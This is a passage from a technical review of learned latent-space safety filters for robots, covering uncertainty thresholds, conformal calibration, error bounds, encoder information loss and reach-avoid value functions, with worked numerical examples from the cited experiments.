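If all five conditions held exactly, the robot would never fail. It would start in K, where some familiar action is predicted to lead back into K. That prediction would be correct, so the robot would stay in K, and the same reasoning would apply to the next step. None of the states it visits would be a real failure, because the classifier and the encoder would miss nothing. In practice, each condition can fail to hold.

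Seo and colleagues assume that the robot begins in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur later. They warn that a filter outside these conditions may take random or overconfident actions. The objective also does little to encourage the robot to return to K once it has left. If the way back passes through a state with a margin of −0.6, but the robot can stay where it is at a margin of −0.5 forever, the fallback policy stays outside K because the value function counts only the lowest margin along the trajectory.

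The classifier's accuracy depends on the failures in the recordings. In one series of Dubins car experiments, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 expert trajectories that never enter the unsafe set, plus up to 1,000 random ones. Accuracy was 0.82 without random trajectories and 0.97 with 1,000. The lower figure is only slightly better than calling every position safe, which would be right about 80% of the time because the obstacle covers about 20% of the 2 m by 2 m map. However, the failures the classifier missed were also unfamiliar, so the uncertainty penalty could still catch them.

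The more dangerous mistake is for the classifier to accept a familiar failure. For an arm that can hold still, one such state may be enough for K to include a failure, because staying there forever meets both conditions for K. For a car that cannot stop, the classifier would have to accept a loop of such states.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that the value function is trained mostly on imagined rollouts in which the fallback policy chooses the actions. It is therefore rarely trained on what a task policy would do, such as dragging a bag along a table, which is what the filter has to evaluate. UNISafe reduces this problem by starting rollouts from recorded states and evaluating each action by the value of the next state, assuming that the fallback policy takes over there. However, the value function must still be accurate in states that only the task policy would visit.

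One can check this against the definition of K by sampling states with a positive learned value and testing whether some familiar action leads from each to another such state. For the car, which has three actions, this would take little compute. States that fail the test would reveal errors in the value function, but not in the world model.

Even an exact value function shows only that suitable actions exist, but the robot needs a policy that finds them. Mootz and colleagues therefore define safety in terms of one backup policy. They call a state recoverable if this policy avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a failure-free region that it never leaves. For a robot arm, that region might be poses in which the arm holds still, away from anything it could knock over. An imperfect policy makes the recoverable set smaller than the kernel, but a simulator can test whether a state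 is recoverable by running the policy once, without searching over actions.

### Does low uncertainty limit the error?

All the other conditions depend on low uncertainty implying a small error, and UNISafe does not enforce this. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even for a transition that counts as familiar. The evidence from other systems is mixed. Cao and Bansal found that disagreement stayed low in a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that disagreement barely tracked physical error, but *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between disagreement and error within rollouts.

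A real limit on the error would let the filter check every possible outcome of an action, as an older method does. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) assume that similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes. Specifically, the distance between two outcomes is at most a known factor times the distance between the states and actions that produced them. If the factor is 1.2 and the robot has already tried the same action in a state 0.1 m away, the action must end within 0.12 m of the recorded outcome. Each recorded transition gives a limit of this kind, and together they confine the outcome to a small region. The robot may take the action only if the whole region is safe.

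Bıyık and colleagues start with a few states connected by routes the robot can already travel and add states from which it can certainly return, whereas the deletion procedure for K starts with everything the classifier accepts and removes states. Both methods exclude what is unknown, but Bıyık and colleagues can guarantee that exploration never enters an unsafe state, provided the factor is large enough. Overestimating the factor only makes their method less efficient. Their method also needs a finite set of states, which rules out a fine grid over hundreds of latent dimensions. UNISafe can work in such a space, but its threshold limits disagreement between predictors, not the distance between a prediction and the real outcome.

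### How long a margin lasts

Suppose, more favourably, that low uncertainty does guarantee a small error. Let η be the greatest possible distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the next observation. Even if η is small, errors can add up, and the filter margin δ may protect the robot only for a while. Seo and colleagues do not analyse this.

Assume that V is L-Lipschitz, which means that the values of two latent states a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. According to the Bellman equation, the best fallback action leads to a predicted state whose value is at least V(z). The real next state lies within η of that prediction, so

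V(real next state) ≥ V(z) − Lη

The filter accepts an action only if the predicted value exceeds δ, so the value after the last accepted action is at least δ − Lη. Each fallback step can lower it by up to another Lη. After k steps, including the accepted one, the value is at least δ − kLη, so the margin is guaranteed to last only δ/(Lη) steps. With δ = 0.1, as in the simulated block task, and an assumed Lη of 0.01, that is 10 steps, or two thirds of a second at 15 steps per second, the camera rate in the Jenga experiment.

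This worst case assumes that all the errors point towards danger. Random errors would partly cancel, but a slippery floor can push the car too far in the same direction at every step. The fallback policy may not recover the margin the robot loses, because the best action only keeps V at its present level while the worst moment is still ahead. The margin is therefore most useful when danger passes quickly. In the example, a car that clears an obstacle in five steps has more margin than it needs, but a robot that must keep an object balanced for a minute is not guaranteed to have enough.

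L may also be large. A classifier that learns from yes-or-no labels tends to jump from safe to unsafe over a short distance, and Nakamura and colleagues show how this affects the value function. Let L_ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of the margin function, and let L_f be the greatest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. They prove that

L ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

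provided that γL_f < 1. This condition is hard to meet. Two Dubins cars with slightly different headings drift apart, and with steps of 0.05 m, L_f is about 1.025 in the car's true coordinates. The theorem then requires a discount factor below about 0.975, whereas Seo and colleagues use 0.9999 for the car. It gives no limit on L at that setting.

Uncertainty failures can make V even steeper, because the fixed penalty in UNISafe's implementation creates a sudden drop at the threshold, and a larger κ makes that drop bigger. Where V falls from 1 to −1 over a tiny distance, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.4 hardly changes where the filter intervenes.

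A latent barrier function can provide a margin that lasts. This is a function h of the latent state whose controller ensures, at every step in the latent model, that

h(z′) ≥ (1 − α) h(z)

for some α greater than 0 and at most 1. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show what remains of this condition when the model's error is at most η per step and h is L-Lipschitz. The right-hand side then falls by Lη. If h starts at −Lη/α or higher, the next value is at least

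−(1 − α)Lη/α − Lη = −Lη/α

so h never drops below that level. With Lη = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the level is −0.1. A reserve of 0.1 is therefore enough indefinitely, whereas the same reserve in V is certain to last only 10 steps.

The barrier function and UNISafe's value function behave differently below zero. At h = −0.1, the barrier condition requires the controller to raise h by 0.01 per step in the model, which exactly offsets the error. The Bellman equation ensures only that some action has V(z′) ≥ V(z). Below zero, this corresponds to α = 0, for which Lη/α has no finite value. Nakamura and colleagues note that methods using reachability values as barrier functions usually impose the barrier condition only inside the safe set, so they lose the property that returns the state to it. UNISafe's value function therefore does not automatically have the lasting margin.

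### When the encoder leaves something out

The result of Lutkus and colleagues also requires that no unsafe physical state map to a latent state in the set that the barrier protects. The set must therefore exclude any latent state that both safe and unsafe physical states map to.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when the observations do not show the danger clearly. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax rose above 72 °C. A filter that used colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter that used only colour images let the wax overheat in 85% of trials. The paper estimates that colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and that infrared images removed 80%. A classifier that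 used only colour images was still right 87% of the time, so its accuracy gave little sign of the problem.

Extra sensors can also help when a failure is easy to see but hard to predict. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was empty in half of the 650 recordings and contained rice in the rest. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With touch sensing, the model did this for only one sequence. UNISafe's uncertainty score would probably not solve this problem. The recordings contain plenty of both outcomes, so the predictors can all learn the same wide spread and agree.

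In the worst case, no later component can make up for information the encoder discards. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, these change in the same way wherever the cart is, so discarding the cart's position does not make the latent model less accurate. In one run, the cart started at rest in the middle, and in another it started 1.5 m along the track, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latent states were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively. UNISafe's margin, uncertainty and safety value depend only on latent states and actions, so with this encoder they would also be the same in both runs.

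Mootz and colleagues also prove that for some systems, no function of the latent state can give a valid lower limit on true safety, and no monitor can distinguish a safe run from a failing one, even with the full history of latent states and actions. In the system they construct, a hidden quantity grows without limit and makes the robot less and less safe, but never affects the latent state. The proof does not rule out every encoder that discards information, because a cautious guarantee may still be possible if the discarded information has a limited effect on safety.

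For less extreme cases, they add a second margin to the one from Lutkus and colleagues. The physical states that share a latent state form its fibre. Choose a reference state in each fibre, and let the fibre defect be the greatest amount by which any reachable state in the fibre is less safe than the reference. If the barrier function does not overstate the safety of the reference states, then

true safety ≥ h(z) − fibre defect at z ≥ −(Lη/α + largest fibre defect)

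In one example, the barrier function is 0.5 and the fibre defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. If the hidden quantity decays more slowly, the worst true safety falls to zero while the barrier function is still 0.5. The final limit in the formula is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. To get a guarantee, the designer must subtract both margins from the barrier function and check that the result still meets the barrier condition.

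Mootz and colleagues then estimated the margins for learned encoders that compress the four numbers describing the cart and pole into two. Adding a training objective that kept the cart's position recoverable from the latent state lowered the median fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated bound left a usable region of the track for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with this objective, compared with none of the 29 trained without it. Model error was on average slightly higher for the encoders trained with the objective, so comparing model errors would not have shown that they were better.

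The comparison is about what one can prove, because all 29 encoders without a usable region also kept the cart on the track. The estimates also required the true physical states, which a robot with cameras does not have. The bound does not yet apply to UNISafe's encoder, because the theory assumes a smooth encoder without memory and UNISafe's also uses the model's previous prediction.

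## How is the uncertainty threshold chosen, and how does it shape the safe set?

The uncertainty threshold ε determines how much the predictors may disagree about a transition before UNISafe counts it as a failure. If ε is too low, the filter forbids ordinary movements, and if ε is too high, it treats hallucinations as safe. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, using recordings they kept out of training.

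### Larger thresholds give larger safe sets

With deterministic dynamics and an exact value function, raising the threshold ε can only add states to the safe set, because it makes more actions available. The safe set for ε = 0.4 therefore lies inside the one for ε = 0.6.

The car's ten predictors can produce an uncertainty score of at most 2.30. If the threshold ε is 2.30 or more, there are no uncertainty failures, and UNISafe has the same safe set as LatentSafe. If ε is lower than the score of every transition, every action, including standing still, is forbidden in every state, so the safe set is empty.

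Between these extremes, each state has its own critical threshold, the lowest ε at which it is safe. Each route from the state that avoids known failures forever has a highest uncertainty, and the critical threshold is the smallest of these values. In the corridor example, if the turning at cell 3 has an uncertainty of 0.6 and every other step has 0.1, cells 1 to 3 share a critical threshold of 0.6. All three are unsafe at ε = 0.59 and safe at ε = 0.6. A second turning at cell 2 with an uncertainty of 0.3 would lower the critical threshold of cells 1 and 2 to 0.3 but leave cell 3 at 0.6. A small change in ε can therefore have a large effect on the safe set where the robot has only one way out.

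If ε is changed in a finished filter, the run-time check on the proposed action uses the new threshold immediately, but the value function reflects the old one until it is retrained.

### Calibration in two steps

Successive moments of a recording depend on each other. A robot in an unusual pose is usually still in it a fraction of a second later, so 200 transitions from one trajectory are not 200 independent examples. Seo and colleagues therefore treat each held-out trajectory as a single example and calibrate in two steps:

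- Within each trajectory, they compute the uncertainty of every transition and find the level that only a fraction α_trans of the transitions exceed. This level is the trajectory's score.
- They sort the scores of all N trajectories and set ε to the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α_cal)(N + 1), rounded up.

For the Jenga robot, N is 30 and both error levels are 0.10. For example, the score of a trajectory with 200 transitions is the highest uncertainty that remains after excluding the 20 most uncertain transitions. Since 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, ε is the 28th smallest of the 30 scores.

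The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that a new trajectory comes from the same source as the 30 old ones and that their order makes no difference. The new trajectory's score is then equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. With probability 28/31, or about 0.903, it is among the lowest 28 and does not exceed ε. In that case, at least 90% of the new trajectory's transitions stay within the threshold.

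For the other trajectories, there is no limit on how many transitions exceed the threshold. In the worst case the guarantee allows, the filter flags 10% of the transitions in nine out of ten trajectories and every transition in the tenth, or 19% overall. Seo and colleagues first describe a simpler aim, which is to keep a familiar transition within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α_cal. That would be 90% for Jenga, but the two steps together guarantee only 81%.

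A stricter version sets α_trans to zero, so that a trajectory's score is its highest uncertainty. This would guarantee that most new trajectories contain no flagged transitions. Seo and colleagues rejected it because the ensemble's estimates are noisy. A single outlier would raise a whole trajectory's score, and ε would become so high that the filter accepted many unfamiliar transitions.

### Thirty trajectories give a rough threshold

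If Seo and colleagues recorded another 30 Jenga trajectories, they would get a different ε, and a different share of future trajectories would stay within it. The guaranteed 0.90 is only the average of this share, called the coverage, over many possible calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of the coverage. If the scores are independent and continuous, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For Jenga this is Beta(28, 3), so about 41% of calibration sets would give a coverage below 0.90, and about 4% would give one below 0.80.

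The same calculation for all three of Seo and colleagues' experiments gives:

| Experiment | Held-out trajectories | Both error levels | Score used as ε | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 500 | 0.05 | 476th smallest | 0.950 | 0.010 |
| Simulated blocks | 100 | 0.05 | 96th smallest | 0.950 | 0.021 |
| Jenga | 30 | 0.10 | 28th smallest | 0.903 | 0.052 |

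The threshold is least certain for Jenga, the only experiment on a real robot, because recordings are harder to collect there and only 30 trajectories were held out for calibration. The widely used tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keep the coverage between 0.88 and 0.92 when the target is 0.90. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the coverage as α(1 − α)/(n + 2) for an error level α and n calibration examples, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many examples. Reducing it to 0.01 for Jenga would take about 900 held-out trajectories, more than the 720 that Seo and colleagues collected for training. They also could not have chosen an α_cal below 1/31, or about 0.03, because the rule would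 have required the 31st smallest of 30 scores.

Seo and colleagues also give a Beta distribution for the coverage, but they calculate its parameters from α_trans instead of α_cal, which is the correct level. The distribution depends on which of the N scores becomes the threshold, and α_cal alone determines that. α_trans affects only the scores themselves. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) likewise derives the parameters from the desired coverage. This error doesn't change the numbers above, because the two levels are equal in all three experiments. It would matter in the stricter version with α_trans = 0, where the published formula gives Beta(31, 0) for Jenga, which is not a valid distribution.

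### The guarantee covers false alarms only

The calibration uses only familiar data, so it limits only how often the filter flags familiar transitions. How many dangerous transitions the filter catches depends on the ensemble, and no choice of α_cal or α_trans limits how many it misses. If the uncertainty scores were random numbers, for example, calibration would still set a threshold that about 10% of familiar transitions exceed, and the guarantee would still hold, but the filter would miss about 90% of dangerous transitions.

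Seo and colleagues argue that a transition that exceeds the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD" (out of distribution, their term for unfamiliar) because familiar transitions rarely exceed it. The reliability of that classification also depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. If 10 transitions in 1,000 are unfamiliar and the filter flags all of them, along with 10% of the 990 familiar ones, only 10 of the 109 flagged transitions, or about 9%, are unfamiliar.

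The filter's actions can also undermine the exchangeability assumption. For the simulated blocks, the calibration trajectories came from the same source as the training data, a task policy acting without a filter. When the filter is running, the fallback policy takes over at difficult moments and may move the robot in ways not found in those trajectories. Cao and Bansal, who use the same two-step calibration to set a limit in their filter, warn that the assumption can fail if the calibration set lacks recovery actions.

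Cao and Bansal also saw that frequent alarms can stall a robot. In a simulation where an arm had to carry a globe past a vase, UNISafe's uncertainty repeatedly crossed the threshold, and the fallback policy kept taking over. They suspect that the ensemble disagrees more often in a task with so many kinds of contact. They saw no stalling when a real arm replayed recorded actions, which they attribute to the lack of a lasting shift away from familiar data.

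### False alarms add up along a route

The value function takes the lowest margin along a trajectory, so a single flagged transition makes the whole trajectory count as a failure. With α_trans = 0.05, the calibration guarantee allows up to 5% of a trajectory's transitions to be flagged, so a 30-step trajectory can contain one. Every familiar trajectory could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still count as a failure.

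In the robot-arm experiments, imagined rollouts last up to 30 steps. If the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each step of a fixed, harmless 30-step route, and the errors are independent, the whole route passes with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In practice, errors probably cluster because neighbouring steps involve similar states, so fewer routes contain a false alarm. If all the false alarms fell on one route in twenty, the other 95% would pass.

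The robot also usually has more than one way to stay safe, and the safety Bellman equation requires only one acceptable action at each step. With two equally good actions and independent errors, the filter wrongly flags both with probability 0.0025, and a 30-step route remains available about 93% of the time. With three actions, this rises to 99.6%. The benefit is smaller if the predictors disagree about every action in a state, as they might under unusual lighting. It disappears at a bottleneck, such as the only turning in the corridor.

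A dangerous action is also more likely to get through when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose every available action is dangerous and the ensemble independently misses each one with 5% probability. With 20 actions, the probability that at least one looks acceptable is 64%. A low miss rate on random transitions can therefore understate the risk for a policy that searches for the best action.

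### Moving the threshold by 0.3

Seo and colleagues tested how sensitive the safe set is to ε in a version of the Dubins car experiment where the car fails if it strays more than 0.6 m to either side of a centre line. The training data consisted of 1,000 trajectories that never did so. The classifier therefore had no recorded failures to learn from, and the filter had to recognise the whole forbidden region by its uncertainty. Seo and colleagues compared value functions for the calibrated threshold and for thresholds 0.3 lower and higher, using the exact solution as the reference:

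| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ε − 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated ε | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Calibrated ε + 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

As expected from nesting, a higher threshold made the filter accept more states, both safe and unsafe. Lowering ε by 0.3 made the filter reject another 8% of the safe states, while raising it by the same amount made it accept more than half of the unsafe ones. A change of 0.3 is only about an eighth of the range from 0 to 2.30, so a designer who picked a threshold by eye could easily miss the good region, which calibration found without any examples of failure.

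This was a favourable case, however, because the region missing from the data was also the forbidden one. If most unfamiliar states were harmless, a low threshold would wrongly exclude more safe states, while a high one would admit fewer unsafe states. Three widely spaced values also cannot show whether the calibrated threshold was the best one, or how quickly detection of unsafe states worsens above it.

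### Calibrating on known hazards

A designer who has recordings of failures can calibrate a filter in the opposite direction, to limit how many failures it misses. Kim and colleagues did this for the robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may or may not contain rice. Their filter predicts the probability of a spill and stops the robot if that probability reaches a threshold. They recorded 50 real spills and set the threshold so that the filter would allow at most 12% of the actions that cause a spill. By the conformal rule, the threshold is the sixth smallest of the 50 probabilities that the model predicted for these spills.

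The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model that also had touch sensing. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill in 14%, close to the target set for both. Because it had less information, the camera-only filter stopped more harmless pours. When the bottle was empty, it stopped the robot in 82% of trials, compared with 40% for the filter with touch sensing.

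Mootz and colleagues (November 2026) measured how many refusals of safe transitions a latent state makes unavoidable. They group similar pairs of latent state and action into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. For example, if 50 of 100 safe transitions are in a cell without hazards, 30 are in a cell with one hazard and 20 are in a cell with nine, the overlap is 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse every hazard only by refusing both cells that contain hazards, along with their 50 safe transitions. It can accept all other cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse to block every recorded hazard.

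Their experiment uses PointMaze, a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a random place, visible to the camera but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it refuses them. Mootz and colleagues count an action as a hazard when the pushes, or the braking afterwards, bring the ball into contact with the block or a wall. They compared three latent states:

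- the planner's own, from a world model trained without safety labels;
- one from a world model trained to predict the safety labels as well;
- one from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

With latent states divided into 100 groups and actions into nine, the overlap was 0.96 to 0.97 for the planner's latent state, 0.94 to 0.96 for the jointly trained one, and 0.44 to 0.46 for the separate encoder. The overlap depends on cell size, and fell to about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37 with 200 groups of latent states. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, so a practical filter may block far fewer safe actions than the overlap would lead one to expect.

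Mootz and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on each latent state and calibrated its threshold on up to 598 held-out hazards. The share of safe actions that the filters refused depended strongly on how many misses the calibration allowed:

| Hazards the filter may miss | Safe actions refused, planner's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
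| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

The jointly trained latent state did about as badly as the planner's own, with 32% refused at the 2% level. These refusals also affected the task: in episodes where the goal was reachable, the planner reached it 72% of the time both without a filter and with the filter on the separate encoder, but 39% of the time with the filter on its own latent state. Compared with no filter, the filter on the separate encoder reduced the share of all episodes ending in contact with a wall from 37% to 6%, and with the block from 11% to 1%.

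The experiment also shows that a low average miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one type of hazard. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within the 2% target, but 15% of those that the block caused. The latent state contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

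A single threshold can fix either the rate of false alarms or the rate of misses, and the quality of the uncertainty score then determines the other. In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate because the method is meant for failures that nobody has recorded. A designer could leave one known kind of failure out of the world model's training data and use it to set ε for a chosen miss rate, but the resulting limit on misses would apply only to failures that resemble the omitted ones.

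### Adjusting the filter margin during operation

Calibration before deployment cannot respond to errors that appear later. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposes ACoFi, a filter that adapts while the robot is running. It uses an ordinary safety value function, without treating high-uncertainty states as failures, and adjusts the minimum value an action needs for the filter to allow it, in effect changing the filter margin δ.

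ACoFi keeps track of how much the value function has overestimated safety. Before the robot acts, Q(z, a) gives the safety value of the action. After the next observation arrives, the filter calculates what this value should have been:

R = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

where z′ now comes from the real observation instead of a prediction. The overestimate is Q − R, or zero if this is negative. The filter stores all past overestimates and finds the level q that a fraction α_t of them exceed. It then allows the task policy's next action only if

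Q(z, a) ≥ q + γδ + (1 − γ) ℓ(z)

With γ = 0.98, δ = 0.1 and ℓ(z) = 1, the right-hand side is q + 0.118. An action with a value of 0.5 passes when q is 0.1 but fails after a series of large overestimates has raised q to 0.45.

The fraction α_t also changes. The designer chooses a target error rate α and a learning rate λ, which Huriot and colleagues set to 0.2 and 0.05 for the car. Whenever an overestimate exceeds q, α_t falls by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which tends to raise q and make the filter stricter. Otherwise, α_t rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. These changes balance when overestimates exceed q on one step in five, which is the target error rate. If α_t gets close to zero, the filter sets q to infinity and switches to the fallback policy. No overestimate can exceed an infinite q, so α_t then rises.

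This mechanism makes the long-run error rate approach α wherever the data come from, so the guarantee holds even though the filter influences its own data. With these settings, the error rate over T steps differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T. That bound is 0.017 after 1,000 steps but 0.57 after 30, so the guarantee is weak for short tasks.

An error here means that the value function was too optimistic by more than q, according to a target calculated from the same value function, not that a collision occurred. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and state that it does not certify the fallback policy. They also claim that in the long run, at least 1 − α of the steps on which the task policy acts will meet the safety constraint, but their proof covers only the average over all steps. If the fallback policy acts on 40% of steps without any errors, an overall error rate of 0.2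 allows errors on a third of the task policy's steps.

In their Dubins car experiment, Huriot and colleagues trained the value function at constant speed, then randomly disturbed the speed and steering. In runs of about 600 steps, the learned safety value was at or below 0.1 on an average of 17.8 steps without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed margin and 2.4 with ACoFi. The gap between the two filters was larger in CarGoal, a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, where the value was negative on 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed margin and 20 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. The number of goals reached fell from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed margin and 0.8 with ACoFi. All the safety figures come from the learned value function, so they do not measure how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

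Huriot and colleagues criticise UNISafe for keeping robots out of unseen regions even when nothing dangerous is there. ACoFi lets the robot enter and becomes stricter only after the value function has overestimated safety. This works best for errors that recur, such as steering that is always weaker than the model predicts. For such errors, Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adapted margin over from one task to the next. The forbidden rectangle in the earlier car example is harder to handle this way because, if the value function stays high all the way to the edge, the first large overestimate may appear only when the car is already inside.

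## What changes when the robot must also reach a target?

UNISafe solves an avoid-only problem, which a robot can satisfy by standing still. The task policy is responsible for progress, and frequent overrides by the filter can leave a task unfinished. In the simulated block task, 8% of runs timed out under UNISafe, compared with 1% under LatentSafe. Hsu and colleagues developed a Bellman equation that includes the target, and the augmented margin can be used in it without further changes.

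### The reach-avoid equation

Let g(z) be a target margin that is zero or more inside the target set and negative outside it. The reach-avoid value function then satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ g(z), maxₐ V(z′) } }

The inner maximum gives the robot credit either for being in the target now or for being able to get there later. The outer minimum cancels that credit if the present state is a failure. V(z) is therefore zero or more only if some policy brings the robot to the target without a failure on the way. (Hsu and colleagues also swap the letters, so their l describes the target and their g the failures.)

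Replacing ℓ with the augmented margin gives

V(z, u) = min{ ℓ̃(z, u), max{ g(z), maxₐ V(z′, u′) } }

Replacing the ordinary margin with the augmented one matters more here than in the avoid-only problem, because a hallucinated jump can now land in the target. Suppose the jump from the earlier example ends in the target, where g = 1. With the ordinary margin ℓ = 1, the arrival has a value of 1, and this false success spreads back to every state that can reach the jump. The augmented margin of −0.6 lowers the arrival's value to −0.6.

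The undiscounted equation again has too many solutions, but the wrong ones now err in the dangerous direction. For a robot parked outside the target with ℓ = 1 and g = −1, every number from −1 to 1 solves the equation, although the correct value is −1. Hsu and colleagues remove the extra solutions with a discount:

V(z) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(z), g(z) } + γ min{ ℓ(z), max{ g(z), maxₐ V(z′) } }

The states with non-negative discounted values provably always lie inside the true reach-avoid set, and they fill more of it as γ approaches 1. For a robot k steps from the target, with safety margin ℓ = 1 throughout and target margin g rising from −1 to 1 on arrival, the discounted value is 2γᵏ − 1. At γ = 0.9, a target more than 6 steps away therefore looks unreachable. In the avoid-only equation, the same discount makes a state look safe when an unavoidable failure is more than 6 steps away. Adding a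 target thus makes the discounting error cautious instead of optimistic, provided that the value function solves the discounted equation exactly.

Learned value functions can predict success where the policy fails. On a simulated lunar lander, Hsu and colleagues measured a false-success rate of 20%. A false success is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the learned policy fails. They therefore recommend simulating the policy before each action and relying on the simulated outcome instead of the network's prediction. With an accurate simulator, this removes false successes by construction. A latent filter would have to use its world model as the simulator, and could accept a simulated arrival only if every step stayed within ε.

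The new objective still has a practical advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. Hsu and colleagues showed this with a simulated particle that always moves upward and can steer only sideways. When two thin obstacles blocked the middle of the map, policies trained on a sum of costs failed to steer around them, while the reach-avoid policy steered correctly from almost every starting position.

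### A short unfamiliar route and a long familiar one

The solvable starts form the reach-avoid set, which begins with the target states that are not failures and grows by repeatedly adding any non-failure state from which a familiar action leads into the set. The procedure for UNISafe's safe set K works in the opposite direction, by deleting states. A state can therefore belong to K because the robot can wait there, but it can join the reach-avoid set only if a chain of familiar transitions leads from it to the target.

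Suppose a delivery robot at a depot has to reach a loading bay. Nothing on the map is a known failure, and each step has the same uncertainty in both directions:

- The short route takes two steps, from the depot to a gate and through the gate to the bay. No recording covers the passage through the gate, which has an uncertainty of 0.9.
- The long route takes five steps, past corners 1, 2, 3 and 4. The step between corners 2 and 3 has an uncertainty of 0.3.
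- A storeroom opens onto corner 1 through a door with an uncertainty of 0.6.
- Every other step has an uncertainty of 0.1, and so does standing still.

Suppose also that every transition above the threshold gets the same fixed penalty, as in UNISafe's implementation.

| Threshold ε | Starts from which the robot can reach the bay | Route from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | The bay itself | None |
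| 0.1 to just below 0.3 | Corners 3 and 4, the bay | None |
| 0.3 to just below 0.6 | Everywhere except the storeroom | Long |
| 0.6 to just below 0.9 | Everywhere | Long |
| 0.9 or more | Everywhere | Short |

The avoid-only safe set is the whole map for any ε of 0.1 or more, since the robot can stand still. At ε = 0.2, UNISafe would classify a robot in the depot as safe even though it has no acceptable route to the bay. If the bay were in unfamiliar territory, so that the last step of both routes had an uncertainty of 0.9, the robot could not reach it from anywhere else at any threshold below 0.9.

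At ε = 0.9 both routes are acceptable, and without a discount both have a value of 1. With a discount of γ = 0.99, the short route is preferred because its value is 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the long route. The original formula, κ(ε − u), gives a different result because it still assigns different margins to transitions below the threshold. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, the lowest margin is 0.1 on the short route and 0.7 on the long one, so the robot takes the long route and would switch only at about ε = 1.84. The two versions of the penalty can therefore lead the robot to choose different routes when it has a target, although they differ little in an avoid-only filter with an exact value function.

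Discounting can also make a workable route appear to fail. At γ = 0.85, where Seo and colleagues begin training on the robot-arm tasks, the long route has a value of −0.11, so the robot appears unable to reach the depot safely until γ increases.

A familiar shortcut can still be risky. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can reach its goal by crossing ice. A successful crossing takes 10 time steps, but half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 30 steps on average, compared with 20 for a detour. As with the bottle that may contain rice, plenty of recordings of both outcomes would keep epistemic uncertainty low, so a threshold on it would not rule out crossing the ice. A world model trained to minimise squared error also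 predicts the average of crossing and falling, which shows no fall. The paper's method instead samples several futures for each plan and averages the time to the goal, counting a fall as the full 50 steps.

### Safety after arrival

The reach-avoid set can differ from the overlap of the states from which the robot can stay safe and the states from which it can reach the target. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. First, staying safe and reaching the target may require incompatible actions. In the depot at ε = 0.2, the robot can wait safely or go through the gate, but it cannot reach the target safely. Second, the reach-avoid set can contain states outside the safe set, because the equation does not cover what happens after arrival. If a car that cannot stop has a target just in front of a wall, arriving counts as a success even though the car then crashes.

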